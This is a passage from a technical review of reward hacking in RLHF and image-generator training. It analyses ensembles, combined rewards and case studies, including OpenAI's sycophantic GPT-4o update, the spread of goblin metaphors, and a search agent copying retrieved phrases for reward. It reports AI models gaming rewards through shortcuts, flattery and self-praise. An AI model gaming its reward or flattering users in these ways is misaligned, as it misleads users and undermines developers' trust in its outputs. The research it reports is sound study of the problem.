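4. Merge all eight experts into one ordinary block. The shared expert supplies 75% of the merged parameters' values and the other seven supply the rest.

The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long. Training it took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single model and four for the ensemble. Fu and Xue trained policies with PPO against each kind of reward, using the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers.

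| Routed experts active in UMM-RM training | Rule used by the four-model ensemble | UMM-RM wins | Ties | UMM-RM loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| 6 | Worst case | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| 6 | Mean minus penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 | Mean | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 4 | Worst case | 27.0% | 63.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | Mean minus penalty | 16.5% | 73.9% | 9.6% |

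Most comparisons were ties, and the version trained with four active experts did worse than the plain mean. The mean was also the hardest of the three ensemble rules to beat, which is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' results. UMM-RM's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources to run.

UMM-RM did not stop overoptimization. The gold score still fell after its peak, though it ended well above the score reached with an ordinary reward model. The gold model had learned from the same comparisons as UMM-RM, so the gold score couldn't reveal a bias that both had learned from the data. The shared expert's share also has to be chosen. When it was 10% instead of 75%, the training reward kept rising late in the run while the gold score fell.

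Using models from different developers is a stronger test of variety than changing the seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run on grade-school mathematics in which the reward was the average log-probability that four evaluators, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, would answer "yes" when asked about a solution. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which may have made the average easier to exploit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a related failure in which the trained model turns a doubt shared by AI judges into a refusal, and using a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

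Afrin and Shihab compared the combination rules on mathematics problems with checkable answers. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers for each of 120 test problems, and each rule picked one using the scores of five judges. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the disagreement penalty for 13, and the best single judge for 9. A perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for 44. On the same problems, the ensemble's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average of the five single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The ensemble reduced the inflation of the winning scores more clearly than it improved the choices, so less inflated scores are not proof of better outputs.

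Other researchers want the benefits of a disagreement signal without the computing resources an ensemble requires. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says they require too many computing resources for large models during training and proposes a single model that estimates the uncertainty of each score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. An uncertainty estimate learned from ordinary outputs could still be wrong about the unusual outputs that a policy finds, as ensemble estimates are.

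The recent work has reduced the computing resources that averaging needs and explained its limits more precisely, but Eisenstein and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between reward models, and a policy can exploit the errors they share.

### Why different attributes need separate treatment

All of these calculations assume that the models estimate the same quantity. Helpfulness and safety scores can be far apart without either being wrong, and treating the gap as uncertainty can lower the reward for a real improvement. Suppose one answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a better answer scores 4 and 1. With λ = 1, the mean minus the variance is 1 for the first answer and 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25 for the second, so the second gets a lower reward even though it is more helpful and equally safe. Taking the minimum across an ensemble protects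 against a member that scores too high, but taking it across attributes makes the lower score the reward even if both scores are accurate.

A reward model for a second attribute is also a poor check on errors in the first model. A confident false answer may score high on helpfulness and still be safe, so the safety score doesn't penalize it. Four more helpfulness models might expose the error, if they don't make the same one. A developer who wants both kinds of protection can average several models within each attribute and then decide how to weigh the attributes against each other, but using five models each for helpfulness and safety requires running ten.

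Many real combinations fall between the two cases. When HPS and PickScore disagree about a vividly coloured picture, one of them may be wrong, or their raters may have had different tastes. Even when they agree, both may be wrong, since image reward models can make the same mistakes. The developer can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, and needs new human judgments of the pictures.

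## Adding a reward for a different attribute: results from image generators

A reward for a different attribute reduces reward hacking only if it falls when the policy exploits the first reward, and by enough to outweigh the gain. Suppose an exploit raises the first reward by g and lowers the second by h. In a weighted sum, the total changes by

w1 × g − w2 × h

so the exploit stops paying once w2 × h is larger than w1 × g. If the second reward doesn't respond to the exploit, h is zero and no weight will help. If it rises too, adding it makes the exploit more profitable.

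In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compare clean and distorted pictures made for the same prompt. The table gives the scores for two of their prompts, with the clean picture's score first. They developed the ArtifactReward score to detect distortions.

| Reward | "A bird above a scissors" | "A handbag left of a toaster" |
|---|---|---|
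| HPS | 0.280 / 0.299 | 0.227 / 0.290 |
| Object detector | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.44 |

For the bird, the sum of the other three rewards is 0.02 higher for the distorted picture than for the clean one, and ArtifactReward easily reverses that. For the handbag, the distorted picture leads by 0.46. ArtifactReward scores the clean picture only 0.35 higher, so the distorted one stays ahead with equal weights. ArtifactReward would need about 1.3 times the weight of each other reward to put the clean picture ahead.

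### Four training settings for Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, the generator from the T2I-R1 experiments, on the training set that Jiang and colleagues used. They ran about 3,000 steps in each of four settings: HPS alone, the object detector alone, the whole-prompt judge alone, and HPS with the detector.

Each single reward mainly improved the scores closest to it. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of composition and prompt match. The scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the judge raised that reward but lowered the HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently in any setting.

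The HPS policy produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but with objects in the wrong places. The detector and judge policies produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

Combining HPS with the detector made the gains steadier, but the pictures were still oversaturated and looked unrealistic. The combination should have helped, because training on either reward lowered the score on the other. But the detector ignores colour, so it does not penalise oversaturation.

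All four settings also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Larger mixtures of rewards can also miss defects. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a policy trained on preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards, and found garbled text, text the prompt hadn't requested, and photographic images when the prompt had asked for another style.

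### A test for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models give lower scores to pictures with such distortions. They collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had marked as clean and one marked as distorted, and recorded which picture each model scored higher. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half a correct answer.

| Reward | Clean higher | Tie | Distorted higher | Accuracy |
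|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Whole-prompt judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance at picking the clean picture. MANIQA and the aesthetic score rated the distorted picture higher more often than chance would explain, so adding either as a reward could encourage distortions. The detector gave most pairs identical scores, but when the scores differed, it rated the clean picture higher in 46 of 59 pairs.

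Hong and colleagues say that existing rewards share a blind spot for distortions. The table supports this for the three rewards they trained on, but ImageReward did much better than chance, and they didn't test it as a training reward. The totals also don't show whether the same pairs misled several rewards. If different pairs misled them, combining the rewards could still help.

ArtifactReward uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's parameters stayed fixed while an automatic procedure improved the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled pictures. In each round, a language model reviewed examples that the vision-language model had got wrong with the current question and proposed new wordings,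 and the procedure kept the ones that best predicted the labels. One resulting question covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The paper doesn't describe a separate set of pictures for final testing, so the 80% figure may be too high for new pictures. Labels of this kind are also uncertain. In *ArtifactLens* (2026), ten people checked 600 pictures for deformed hands, and the disputed cases included hands that were small, blurred or partly hidden.

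### Training with ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their four settings and to the four-reward T2I-R1 mixture. They tested the resulting models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table gives the ratings for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, without and then with ArtifactReward.

| Other training rewards | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
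|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.296 / 0.300 | 0.452 / 0.576 | 0.612 / 0.547 |
| Detector | 0.291 / 0.315 | 0.410 / 0.555 | 0.440 / 0.507 |
| Whole-prompt judge | 0.321 / 0.334 | 0.475 / 0.560 | 0.506 / 0.510 |
| HPS + detector | 0.319 / 0.334 | 0.481 / 0.577 | 0.596 / 0.521 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.337 / 0.344 | 0.495 / 0.558 | 0.568 / 0.520 |

Realism rose in every row, while consistency changed much less. Aesthetic ratings fell in all three settings that included HPS, including for the 7-billion-parameter model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If GPT-4o gives saturated pictures higher aesthetic ratings, as HPS does, people might not find the new pictures worse, but the study has no human ratings of the trained models' pictures.

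Reward hacking did not always leave a generator with lower ratings than it had before training. The untrained 1B model scored 0.242 for consistency, 0.355 for realism and 0.379 for aesthetics, and every trained version scored higher on all three, despite the distortions. Training the 7B model on HPS alone, however, lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency from 0.434 to 0.416. With the detector added, realism was 0.570 and consistency 0.478, both higher than before training, although malformed objects remained.

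Results from other judges were mixed. On LMM4LMM, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and the detector raised the 1B model's total from 0.985 to 0.993 but left the 7B model's at about 1.015. On EvalAlign, which scores how faithfully pictures match reality and the prompt, the existing rewards changed neither model's score by more than 0.04 from its starting value, while adding ArtifactReward brought gains of 0.06 to 0.21. The EvalAlign table appears to contain a copying error, because its 7B results for the detector alone and for HPS with the detector are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward.

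### HPSv2 with CLIP

Researchers often add a second reward to HPS to correct its flaws. *E-GRPO* (2026) adds CLIPScore because training on HPSv2.1 alone can oversaturate pictures. Reward hacking can also occur with the newer HPSv3. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes training on HPSv3 that produced a high-scoring picture that violated details of the prompt.

*Pref-GRPO* tests HPSv2 with and without CLIP on FLUX.1-dev. With HPSv2 alone, picture quality collapsed around step 160 and colours became severely oversaturated, while the reward kept rising. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether pictures followed the prompt and whether they had the requested style. These two scores and GenEval are percentages.

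| Training reward | Followed prompt | Requested style | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 83.9 | 62.9 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 75.2 | 59.3 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 86.1 | 67.3 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, as win rates | 64.3 | – | 68.1 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.5 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

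Adding a CLIP reward reversed the damage to prompt-following, which CLIP measures. According to the paper, the sample pictures showed less reward hacking, but still some. The condition predicts this partial improvement if oversaturation barely affects CLIPScore, although the paper includes no measurement of this effect.

ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetic score were all higher after training on HPSv2 than before. The paper treats these three as independent measures of quality, but none of them reflected the oversaturation. The paper doesn't specify which checkpoint it scored, so the scores may come from before the collapse.

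The paper traces the collapse to group normalisation amplifying the small differences between nearly tied scores. HPSv2 gives similar pictures especially close scores, which fits the fact that collapse came earlier with HPSv2 than with UnifiedReward.

To avoid this, *Pref-GRPO* has a vision-language model compare every pair of pictures in a group and uses each picture's share of wins as its reward. In a group of eight, a picture that beats five others gets 5/7. Win rates are more spread out than the original scores, which *Pref-GRPO* argues is why they help, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the extra spread cancels out. Eight nearly identical pictures with a clear ranking still produce full-sized advantages.

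Win rates limit the benefit of one extreme score. In a group of eight, a picture that scores far above seven tied ones has an advantage of 2.47 under ordinary scoring. If the win rates rank all eight from best to worst, the top picture's advantage is 1.43, however large its lead in score.

The UnifiedReward rows show the effect of win rates separately from that of a better judge. Converting UnifiedReward's scores to win rates reduced a drift towards unnaturally dark pictures, but raised prompt-following by only 0.7 points. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1 points, so most of the benchmark gain came with the new judge. The paper calls the change to relative comparisons "the key stabilizing factor", which may be right about the dark pictures.

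The pairwise reward was a better first reward, so it caused less damage for CLIP to correct. Adding CLIP raised prompt-following from 69.5 to 70.0 and GenEval from 70.5 to 71.3. All four image-quality scores fell slightly, and the paper reports no obvious reward hacking.

### GenEval with a human-preference reward

Rewards based on exact rules can leave out even more of a picture's quality. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained generators on GenEval alone. The resulting images often had the right objects but simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding HPS kept the objects and produced richer scenes.

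The paper reports that the added reward made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but that shortcuts could still take over after enough training, so it also recommends stopping early. The evidence is sample pictures, and the paper doesn't measure how long the delay lasted or report how many pictures had each fault. HPS probably penalises an empty background, but the HPS runs on Janus-Pro show that it can be exploited in other ways.

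Liang and colleagues also found that a KL penalty mainly slowed the process. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiment, by contrast, pictures were much better with the penalty at the same GenEval accuracy. *Flow-GRPO* measured picture quality with an independent score, whereas Liang and colleagues describe how their samples looked, so the disagreement remains open.

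The added rewards slowed progress on the original task. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the paper's PPO method scored 0.976 on GenEval when trained on it alone and 0.924 when trained equally on GenEval, CLIP and HPSv2.1. GRPO's score fell from 0.962 to 0.771. All runs lasted 300 iterations, and the combined runs divided their prompts equally among three datasets, so part of the drop may come from less training on GenEval prompts.

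Their PPO method trains a critic that uses the image generator's own network to predict each reward separately. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, separate predictions gave a GenEval score of 0.499, compared with 0.424 with a single prediction for all the rewards. The performance loss from extra rewards therefore depends partly on how the training algorithm handles them.

*Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports a similar drop with Flow-GRPO. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 56.6 on GenEval2, a successor to GenEval, when GenEval2 was the only reward. With CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 added, its GenEval2 score was 39.9, while its PickScore on a separate set of prompts rose from 19.33 to 22.07.

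### Remedies that add no reward

Other methods keep a single reward and limit how the policy can exploit it. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to the images whose rewards seem least reliable, initially the 10% with the highest uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by comparing each image's rank on the training reward with its average rank on two helper models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on average on the helpers, its uncertainty is 0.6.

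GARDO also resets the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy at least once every 100 updates, so the penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. To keep pictures varied, it multiplies each positive advantage by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. The table shows results from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. None of these runs used HPSv3 or PickScore in training.

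| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on every rollout | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

GARDO matched the GenEval score of unrestrained GRPO and avoided most of the fall in HPSv3. An ordinary KL penalty kept HPSv3 higher but left GenEval 14 points lower. Removing the division by the standard deviation helped only slightly, so amplified differences between nearly tied scores explain little of the damage here. They may matter more with HPSv2, whose scores are closer together than those of a rule-based reward.

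He et al. also compared GARDO with training on a weighted sum of 0.8 × OCR, 0.1 × aesthetic score and 0.1 × ImageReward. The weighted sum improved OCR more slowly. They present this as evidence that GARDO is superior, but the comparison covers only the OCR reward and not picture quality, which the other rewards were meant to improve.

GARDO still needs the helper models and inherits their errors. In the test by Hong and colleagues, the aesthetic score was higher for the distorted picture in 118 of 202 pairs. If both helpers rank a distorted picture highly, GARDO detects no disagreement and applies no penalty.

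Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, address exploits that depend on tiny changes to a picture. They work with methods that calculate how each pixel affects the reward and adjust the generator accordingly. Such methods can find changes that raise the score sharply without any visible improvement. Kim and Sim replace the reward at a picture x with an estimate of the lowest reward nearby:

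r(x − ρ × gradient / length of the gradient)

The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, so this moves the picture a distance ρ in the opposite direction before scoring it. A picture that scores well only because of a fragile pattern loses more of its score than one whose slight variations also score well. The full method makes a similar small change to the generator's parameters.

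The gains depended heavily on the starting method. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a training method called AlignProp, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 24.9 to 32.0 and ImageReward from 0.03 to 0.53. On Stable Diffusion 3, with another method called ReFL, the scores rose only from 31.2 to 31.4 and from 1.15 to 1.17. Because the training reward rose too, some of the improvement may come from more effective training in general. One of the largest gains is also uncertain, because the main results list an ImageReward of 1.45 with a method called DRTune, while the paper's text and ablation table both give 0.90.

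Kim and Sim also tested their method with several rewards, so its effect can be compared directly with that of adding another reward. Adding an aesthetic reward to HPSv2 and PickScore changed the held-out ImageReward score by +0.001 with ReFL and −0.025 with DRTune. Their method raised the score by 0.010 to 0.076, with or without the aesthetic reward. In these tests, adding another reward of a similar kind was less effective than making better use of the existing ones.

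Their method is unlikely to correct a broad bias such as HPS's tendency to score vivid colours higher. If slightly less saturated pictures score almost as well, the lowest nearby reward is almost the same as the original. A separate reward for natural colour could change the ranking, provided that it falls as saturation rises.

Some faults come from the training algorithm. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes work that traces visual noise, which reward models can mistake for texture, to excess randomness in sampling. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes a rapid decline in quality to a failure of clipping, the rule that limits the size of each update. After clipping was repaired, separate quality scores stayed higher at similar training rewards. Fixing such faults in the algorithm avoids the need to balance another reward.

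An added reward is most useful when the generator needs to improve at something the first reward leaves out. ArtifactReward raised the 7B Janus-Pro's realism from 0.547 to between 0.63 and 0.66. GARDO has no reward for realism and mostly preserved existing quality, although HPSv3 scores rose from 9.70 to 12.17 when He and colleagues used GARDO with DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO.

### Who judged the pictures

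Automatic judges supplied most of these results, and some were closely related to the training rewards.

| Study | Generators | Main judges | Overlap with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro 1B and 7B | GPT-4o and fine-tuned AI judges | Different models, but ArtifactReward and the realism ratings look for similar faults |
| *Pref-GRPO* | FLUX.1-dev | Gemini 2.5 Pro, PickScore, ImageReward, aesthetic score | PickScore and ImageReward belong to the same family as HPSv2 |
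| Liang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium | The training rewards and sample pictures | Complete for the scores |
| He and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3, PickScore, CLIPScore, ImageReward, aesthetic score | ImageReward and the aesthetic score select the rollouts to penalise |
| Kim and Sim | Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3, FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward, 17 people | HPSv2 is the training reward, and the other two models belong to its family |

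Only Kim and Sim had people compare pictures from the trained generators, and they describe their study as too small for firm conclusions. *Pref-GRPO* instead checked its main judge, Gemini, against people. On 400 questions about whether a picture met a requirement, Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators 83% of the time.

The results tables in the five papers don't show how much scores varied between random seeds. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) found so much of this variation in one method for training flow models that it advises caution about early leads. Small differences, such as the 0.7-point gain from win rates, could therefore be noise. The realism gain from ArtifactReward is better supported because it appeared in all ten comparisons, across five reward settings and two model sizes.

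## When the added reward is itself exploited

Adding a reward can make reward hacking worse in two ways. The policy can exploit errors in the new reward, which had no effect on the training score before that reward was added. The new reward can also outweigh an existing one that was limiting a fault.

### Errors that start to pay

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a faulty reward to see what would happen. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on

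total reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

An AI judge graded each answer against a written checklist to produce the clean score. The bonus was 1 if the answer contained a particular shortcut and 0 otherwise. The four shortcuts were using certain words, following a fixed format, adding blessings, and praising the answer itself. Wang and colleagues tested each shortcut on instruction-following prompts and on health questions, for a total of eight runs.

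In six of the eight runs, the policy learned the shortcut, and the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, it never learned the shortcut, which the paper attributes to the policy rarely producing the rewarded behaviour. The table gives scores on a separate instruction-following test for models trained on instruction-following prompts, and on a health test for models trained on health prompts.

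| Training reward | Instruction following | Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| With bonus for format | 27.3 | – |
| With bonus for blessings | – | 43.2 |

The self-praise bonus left both models worse than they were before training. Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark where an AI judge compares answers. The self-praising instruction model scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score alone.

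The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, usually earlier when the shortcut was already more common among good answers. Self-praise was rarer in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it on either kind of prompt. Blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers to health questions, and exploitation began at step 68. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a shortcut and a good answer occur together, the clean reward reinforces both. If so, an accurate reward can help the policy find the flaw in another reward.

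A smaller weight on the bonus delayed the start of the exploitation but didn't necessarily slow its spread. In the format run, the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps, whether the weight was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Group normalisation may explain this, because the bonus alone sets the advantages whenever the clean scores are tied.

### Outvoting the main reward

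The following numbers are invented. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than an equally good plain one, and a user-approval reward scores it 1 higher. If user approval has a weight of 0.5, the net effect of flattery is

−0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = +0.1

The main reward penalises flattery exactly as before, but training now favours it. Any weight above 0.4 has this result.

The small net gain can have a large effect. If 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering, KL-penalised training with β = 0.1, solved exactly, reduces that share to 0.2% under the main reward alone but raises it to 23% under the summed reward.

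Testing changes to the rewards one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a flattering answer starts with a net penalty of 0.4, and two separate changes each add 0.25 to its score. Either change alone leaves a penalty of 0.15, but both together produce a gain of 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for when training increases sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under light optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, their averages combine in the same way. An added reward that favours agreement can therefore make training increase sycophancy even if the main reward favours correction. This happens when the added reward's average margin for agreement,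 multiplied by its weight, exceeds the main reward's average margin for correction.

Under stronger optimisation, rare high-scoring answers matter more than the average score. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while agreeing answers score −0.5 nine times in ten and 2 one time in ten. Agreeing answers average −0.25, so they become slightly rarer under weak optimisation (β = 10). At β = 1, where optimisation is stronger, they become more common, because the ones that score 2 gain more probability than the others lose. A developer who checked only a lightly trained model would see sycophancy fall.

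Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to the people who compare answers. If raters favour answers that match the user's view, the reward model learns to do the same. This is a particular risk for a reward based on users' own reactions, because users are rating answers that confirm or correct their own beliefs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

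The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI, the changes had "looked beneficial individually", but together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

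OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published neither the reward weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. The new reward may have outweighed the primary one, as in the invented example, or only diluted it. Dilution would weaken the primary reward's penalty for flattery but couldn't turn it into a gain, so something else would still have had to push the model towards flattery.

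OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so this one shared a source of bias with the added reward. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the update, which it later said was "the wrong call".

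OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release by monitoring early use and feedback. It hasn't published the reward curves from training, but a rising total reward would not have revealed the problem, because more flattery raises the approval reward if users approve of flattery.

### The goblin metaphors

A reward can also create a habit that spreads to prompts where the reward doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose again with GPT-5.4.

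The optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

To find the cause, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

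This comparison controls for the task but not for other differences between the answers. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. A stricter test would replace only the creature metaphor and score the answer again, much as Mannering and colleagues edited one facial attribute at a time.

Both the total reward and the average Nerdy reward go up when the policy uses a metaphor that the Nerdy reward favours, so neither could have revealed the fault. The habit didn't show up as a drop in any evaluation either. OpenAI found it because users' complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone led to an investigation, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included.

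OpenAI applied the reward only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts without those instructions. The same network answers both kinds of prompt, so an update made for one can change its answers to the other.

Reusing the model's outputs can then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures.
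2. The policy produces more creature metaphors in its rollouts.
3. Developers include some of those rollouts in the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.
4. The fine-tuned model uses the metaphors more readily, so its own rollouts contain more of them.

Removing the reward stops the first step of the loop, but the metaphors are still in the data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to avoid them. It published no experiment that separates the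 effect of the reused outputs from the effect of the reward, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

An unwanted preference can spread in this way even if it makes up very little of the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a policy on scores from two AI judges that differed in a hidden trait. The difference between the judges' scores accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance. In both settings tested, the policy picked up the trait when the reward included that difference, but not when the reward was just the judges' average.

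### A search agent paid for each behaviour separately

In both OpenAI cases, the added reward seems to have favoured something its designers didn't want. Verma gives an example in which every reward described a desirable behaviour. A 4-billion-parameter agent answered questions with the help of a search tool, and its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- Correctness, measured by how many words the answer shares with the reference answer (F1).
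- Grounding, which pays when the words of the answer also appear in the passages that the agent retrieved.
- A cost penalty for each search.
- A redundancy penalty for repeating similar searches.
- A penalty for malformed tool calls.

Each reward term counts in full whether or not the answer is right. At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score had risen to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Early tests in this project had only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

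Verma writes that the agent learned to "search a lot", but the accompanying table lists about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at about 88%. This suggests a different exploit, in which the agent searches once and copies a phrase from the results. It then gets the grounding reward, loses little reward for searching and can't be penalised for repetition. If the grounding and accuracy figures describe the same answers, at least 68% of answers were grounded in a passage but did not exactly match the reference.

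Verma replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (the other four terms combined)

The factor in front of the brackets is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. The next table applies both formulas to two invented answers.

| Answer | F1 | Other terms combined | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, after three searches | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
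| Mostly wrong, after one search | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

The plain sum favours the mostly wrong answer because the other terms make up for its low F1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same flaw in checklist rewards.

According to Verma, the gate stopped the reward hacking. It can't help when nearly all answers are wrong, because the other reward terms, including the penalties, then have almost no effect. A completely wrong answer is therefore penalized no more after ten searches than after one.

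The evidence that the plain sum caused the collapse is weaker. When Verma doubled the maximum response length, the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the length limit wasn't the cause. But in a later test without the gate, the agent's performance declined but did not collapse. That test also used Clip-Cov, a change to the training algorithm that preserves variety in the agent's outputs. The gate therefore seems to improve the result more than it prevents collapse.

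The extra rewards were still useful. When Verma trained the agent on correctness alone, it made many unnecessary searches, and the run collapsed before Verma stopped it at around step 600.

### Auditing each component

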